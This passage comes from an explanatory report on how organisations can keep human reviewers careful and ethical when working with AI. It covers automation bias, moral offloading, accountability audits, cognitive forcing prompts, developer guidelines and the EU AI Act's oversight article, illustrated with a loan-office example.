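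The outside researchers should therefore withhold individual scores from managers, use them only to compare groups, and delete the names on an agreed date. Staff representatives should be able to check that they have done so. This would also make the data more reliable, since a handler who fears a bad appraisal has less reason to report an error.

Measuring behaviour can also change it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary searches, only 10% of which contained a target. Further experiments suggested that planted targets made similar ones seem more common but did little to help people find targets that looked different. A claims office that plants many misread exclusions might make its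 handlers better at spotting misread exclusions but no better at noticing other errors.

Five planted cases among 180 should raise vigilance less than 50 among 300. Every group should get the same number, so that any extra vigilance affects them all. The office should also vary the type of problem and replace cases that nearly everyone catches. In Buser and colleagues' study, average scores rose over the years, perhaps partly because screeners had learned to recognise the images. Once most people score above 90%, differences between groups also become hard to detect.

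A few randomly chosen teams could receive no planted cases. If an audit of real refusals finds that these teams let through more unfair refusals than other teams with the same access to the AI, the planted cases are probably making people more careful.

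## How to keep people's standards from slipping

A bank that finds its loan officers becoming less careful should choose a remedy that fits the cause. For example, teaching an officer the AI's error rate won't help if she gives the AI vague instructions because she would rather not know what it does.

Most experiments on remedies measured accuracy rather than ethical conduct, and they used AI systems with no reputation for good character. They are useful evidence about what makes people check a machine's work, but only indirect evidence about what would keep people honest or considerate when they work with a principled AI.

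### Explicit instructions instead of vague goals

Requiring people to give AI explicit instructions is one way to address moral offloading, because it makes it harder to profit from a dishonest act they didn't ask for. In research where people delegated the reporting of a die roll to AI, far more were honest when they had to write the reporting rules than when they could turn a dial towards profit. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about that research, Nils Köbis proposes limiting instructions that state only a goal in sensitive fields such as finance, and keeping logs of what people delegate.

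His colleague Zoe Rahwan points out that a log can show that someone told an AI to maximise profit, but not whether they meant it innocently. Köbis also describes follow-up work, led by Neele Engelmann, in which explaining how a system worked did not reduce unethical use. But people misused a setting less when it was labelled "maximize cheating" rather than "maximize profit". Relabelling the dial in the original experiment made no difference, so a label may have to be this blunt to work.

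A bank could have a loan officer list the grounds on which the AI may refuse applicants, instead of letting her tell it to keep losses down. Writing the list takes time, and fixed rules will fit some applicants badly. Rules don't guarantee honesty either, since about a quarter of people in the die-roll study wrote dishonest ones.

A simpler option is for the AI to restate a vague goal and ask the officer to confirm it. It might reply that it will look for loans that are unlikely to be repaid, and won't treat irregular income alone as a reason to flag one. Unlike a question that offers her a choice between fair and unfair methods, this restatement doesn't imply that the unfair ones are available.

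### A named person who answers for the check

Making one person answerable is meant to counter diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced most events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors.

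The classic test of accountability is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though that may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and work more carefully.

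It also matters what the person answers for. In the earlier calculation, the officer rereads a file when *q* × *s* × *m* × *B*, the distress she can expect to avoid by rereading, exceeds the trouble, *c*. A better AI lowers *m*, the chance that nobody else would spot the mistake, so answering for bad outcomes motivates her less. Suppose the bank also audits a share *a* of her files to see whether she reviewed them properly, and a finding of carelessness would trouble her by an amount *A*. She then rereads when

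*q* × *s* × *m* × *B* + *a* × *A* > *c*.

Audits give a reviewer a reason to check the AI's work that doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Auditing one file in twenty is enough by itself if being found careless would bother her more than twenty times as much as rereading a file. Auditors have to look for evidence of thought, such as a note on what made a file doubtful, because a person can open every file and take in little.

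Accountability also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide and did worse at their own part of a task, though they shared more resources with their AI partner, which did better. Naming someone as responsible may achieve nothing if that person lacks the time or authority to disagree. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that someone can be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine. Since people already tend to blame the human in a human-AI team, the bank could end up with someone to blame who doesn't review carefully.

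### Recording the person's judgement first

An officer who records her own view before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Recording it first is meant to reduce automation bias, and it also gives her practice in judging. The loan officer already drafts her refusals before the AI reads them. The bank could also have her mark the drafts she doubts before the AI flags any.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence and then saw an AI's answer. When the answers differed, people switched to the AI's 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they were most confident. So an initial judgement can protect a person from bad advice, but a confident person may also reject good advice.

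In a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may have made clinicians less accurate. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who formed their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did reliably better, by about nine points. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, who scored 75%.

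*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also suggests that encouraging distrust can backfire. It tested members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the only kind of excessive trust it measured was following bad advice, while the loan officer's main risk is missing a problem the AI never mentions.

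Making people contribute ideas before a chatbot writes for them need not make the whole job longer. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay on the four-day working week. Some could ask a chatbot to write text immediately. Others had only a tutoring chatbot until they had stated a position and at least one argument for it. Everyone then checked AI-written passages for errors, without help. People who had to contribute first spent longer writing and less time checking, and total time did not differ reliably between the groups.

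Another group gained access to text generation after the same delay, regardless of what they had written. They spotted errors about as accurately as people who had to contribute first, but more slowly. The researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the comparison can't firmly establish that contributing matters more than waiting.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

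A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that requires a person to think before accepting an AI's answer. It mainly targets automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such interruptions reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, though they may need the interruptions least.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports one of the clearest recent successes. Students received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four sound and four flawed. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half also had to write a reason for each decision.

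| What students did | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 65% | 81% |
| Chose and wrote a reason | 41% | 86% |

Writing reasons made students more selective without making them distrust good advice. But many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding", and 16% of students who had to write them still accepted all eight suggestions.

Having people write reasons takes much more time per error avoided when the AI is rarely wrong. Students who had to write reasons each accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion than students who didn't. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was about three minutes longer for those who had to write reasons, so avoiding one flawed suggestion took roughly three minutes. If 5% of the suggestions had been flawed instead of half, and writing reasons had helped as much with each flawed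 one, avoiding one would have taken about half an hour. With a reliable AI it could take even longer, because people tend to overlook rare errors.

Other prompts have done less well. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts. A prompt about the plan's assumptions led to less overreliance than one asking what would happen if a step changed, but neither reduced it significantly compared with no prompt. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt was also associated with less accurate feedback. Participants rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, so an organisation shouldn't choose between prompts by asking staff which they prefer.

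*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found that such interventions worsen automation bias. In a second experiment by Skitka, neither adding the word "Verify" to an aid's instructions nor telling people during training that they must verify had any effect.

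Explaining the typical errors worked somewhat better. Students who learned how people over-rely on automation followed, on average, 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The explanation didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to announce, which is closer to what the loan officer has to do.

The simplest change may be to make disagreeing with the AI as easy as agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A bank that requires a written reason only for overriding the AI therefore encourages officers to agree with it. The bank could require a reason for some agreements too.

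### Leaving people some real moral decisions

Dividing the work between people and the AI is meant to counter crowding out and moral deskilling. The driving experiments suggest that a machine should give people time to decide, as automatic braking did, instead of deciding for them, as automatic steering did. In the loan office, this means giving an officer some cases to handle entirely herself, including reading the file, making the decision and telling the applicant.

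The bank has to choose these cases deliberately. If officers choose, they may hand over the distressing ones, and if the AI keeps all the easy ones, new officers will have none to learn on. A random selection at each level of difficulty avoids both problems. Rahwan also recommends letting people do a task themselves if they want to, because most participants in the natural-language studies preferred to.

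If the officer judges worse than the AI, applicants are harmed. The bank can reduce that harm by having the AI review her decision before the letter goes out. She would then get correction as well as practice, though knowing that the AI will check her decision might make her less careful. No experiment has shown how many decisions people need to make to keep their moral judgement from getting worse.

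### Occasional work without the AI

Working without the AI is meant to counter deskilling, and it shows whether a decline has carried over to unaided work. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argues that a pilot who switches off the computer to practise is probably better at monitoring it the rest of the time. This is an opinion rather than a finding, and pilots who choose to practise may be more diligent anyway. The colonoscopy studies also have conflicting results on whether skill declines with AI use.

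In the invented loan example, practising without the AI can let through more unfair refusals than it prevents. With the AI, the officer's team caught 92 of every 100 unfair refusals. She caught 60 alone before the AI arrived, and 40 alone after relying on it. Suppose practice keeps her at 60 but doesn't affect how carefully she works with the AI. For every 100 unfair refusals she handles alone, 32 more get through during practice than if she had used the AI, and 20 fewer get through during an outage than if she hadn't practised. Practice therefore reduces the total that get through only if outages take up more than 1.6 times as much of the year as practice does. If she practises for 5% of the year, the AI would have to be offline for more than 8% of it.

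Few systems are that unreliable, so the bank should let her work alone in the morning and have the AI check her decisions in the afternoon, before any letters go out. The main drawbacks are the delay and the time it takes her.

### How the AI itself can help

An AI that states what it hasn't checked could reduce complacency. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends stating a model's goals and limits, but general warnings seem weak. In Tao and colleagues' study, students who didn't have to give reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, despite seeing a notice that AI content can include mistakes. Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce.

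A specific statement might do better because it tells the officer where to look. The AI could say that it compared the applicant's income with the tax return but didn't check whether a recent illness explains the fall. The statement has to be accurate, since she may assume the AI has checked everything it doesn't list.

When reasonable people differ on a moral choice, the AI can set out the considerations and leave the decision to the person. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested a similar change in wording with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, participants chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only provided a descriptive flag, their decisions were as unbiased as those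 made without AI.

This protects people from a bad AI, but it could also deprive them of a good one's help. A biased officer might stay biased if the AI only described the file. The bank could therefore have the AI give a clear verdict when a refusal breaks the bank's fairness policy, and leave the decision to the officer when the policy doesn't settle it. Some officers will find making that decision stressful, so the AI should still help them think it through.

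A refusal that names the specific problem and offers an honest alternative can make a loan officer less likely to read the AI's later silence as approval. If she asks for a letter that falsely gives low income as the reason for a rejection, the AI can say that it won't give that reason because the file shows the bank had reached its lending limit, and offer to write a truthful letter instead. When the AI complies, it could mention any unresolved doubt, such as whether a literally true sentence will mislead the applicant. It shouldn't add a reminder to every answer that compliance isn't approval, because people will soon stop reading it. Researchers have yet to test whether such wording changes what people do next.

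Firmness is meant to keep people from exploiting an AI. People cooperated much more with a firm AI once they could chat with it. In the loan office, if the AI refused an officer's messy files until she took her share of them, applicants might have to wait. It could instead process the urgent files, tell her that the next few are hers, and have the queue assign them to her.

### What developers ask of their models

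Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude covers some of this behaviour. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the same reliance may not be acceptable if they have said they want to improve. The constitution also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do the work badly, though it need not always explain why.

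Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should help people make their own decisions, without steering or flattering them. The October 2025 version added that models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

These are stated aims, and a model may not always meet them. Even if it did, that would not show that people keep their own standards. A developer could also undermine its guidelines by training models on user ratings, since Claude's users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which they sought moral verdicts. To test whether the guidance on independent thinking has an effect, the developer could randomly give people a model that follows it or an equally capable one that doesn't, and later compare how they handle moral problems alone.

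The guidelines also focus on what is good for the user. An officer might endorse never rereading a file, but the applicants whose cases she handles could reasonably object. Guidance for AI at work would have to account for their interests too.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses human oversight in Article 14, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

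- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The duty concerns awareness, which may not be enough. Skitka's training on automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. The officer's workload, for instance, is largely up to the bank rather than the provider. The paper also argues that the awareness requirement is difficult to enforce.

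For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but the two crew members monitored the same screen together. Separate verification could work better, particularly if neither person sees the other's answer before answering.

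The article was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

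Annex III includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, but it may not cover a system that only reviews an officer's refusals of business loans. The amendments also softened a separate duty to train staff, which already applies. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When is human effort worth preserving?

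If the AI is better than people at a check, making people do it too could waste their time and introduce errors. Two studies support this objection. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone scored 87%, slightly higher than clinicians working with it, though the difference was not reliable. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study would have made more correct decisions if they had always followed the better AI.

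Whether a careful second reading is worthwhile depends on what it adds. Let *u* be the share of unflagged refusals that are unfair, and *g* the increase in the chance of spotting one when the officer reads carefully. *H* is the harm that she prevents by spotting it, *c* is the cost of her time, and *w* is the harm she can expect to do by changing decisions that were right. Careful reading is worthwhile when

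*u* × *g* × *H* > *c* + *w*.

In the loan example, suppose 100 of 1,000 draft refusals are unfair and the AI flags 90 of these and nothing else. Ten unfair refusals remain among the other 910. The officer finds six of them if she reads carefully and two if she doesn't, so careful reading saves four more applicants from an unfair refusal. At five extra minutes per file, it takes her about 76 more hours, or 19 hours for each of those applicants. That may well be justified if an unfair refusal would force someone to close their shop.

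If the AI caught 99 of the 100, she would need nearly 190 hours of the same care to spare one applicant. The bank could probably do more good by having her spend that time phoning applicants or helping them with appeals.

This calculation leaves out some reasons to keep people involved, such as their ability to take over or to notice that the bank's standard is itself unfair, so the answer depends on more than average accuracy.

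| What to ask | The AI can take over the check if | People should keep checking if |
|---|---|---|
| Who would find the errors the AI misses? | People would miss most of them too | People would find many of them |
| Is there an agreed right answer? | The bank can test decisions against a clear standard | Reasonable people disagree about what is fair |
| What happens after a mistake? | Applicants find out and can easily appeal | The harm stays hidden or is hard to undo |
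| Who takes over if the AI fails? | The bank has a tested backup | The same officers have to do the work |
| Does it matter who decides? | Applicants care only about the result | Applicants have good reason to want a person to consider their case |

The answers can differ within a single job. An officer may not need to stay good at adding up income, but she may need to keep judging whether a fall in income reflects a bad business or a bad year. The answers can also change when the AI is updated. After every major update, the bank could have its most careful officers read a random sample of unflagged files without telling them what the AI had concluded. If they repeatedly found nothing wrong in files that outside reviewers knew to be unfair, asking the whole office to read more carefully would not protect anyone.
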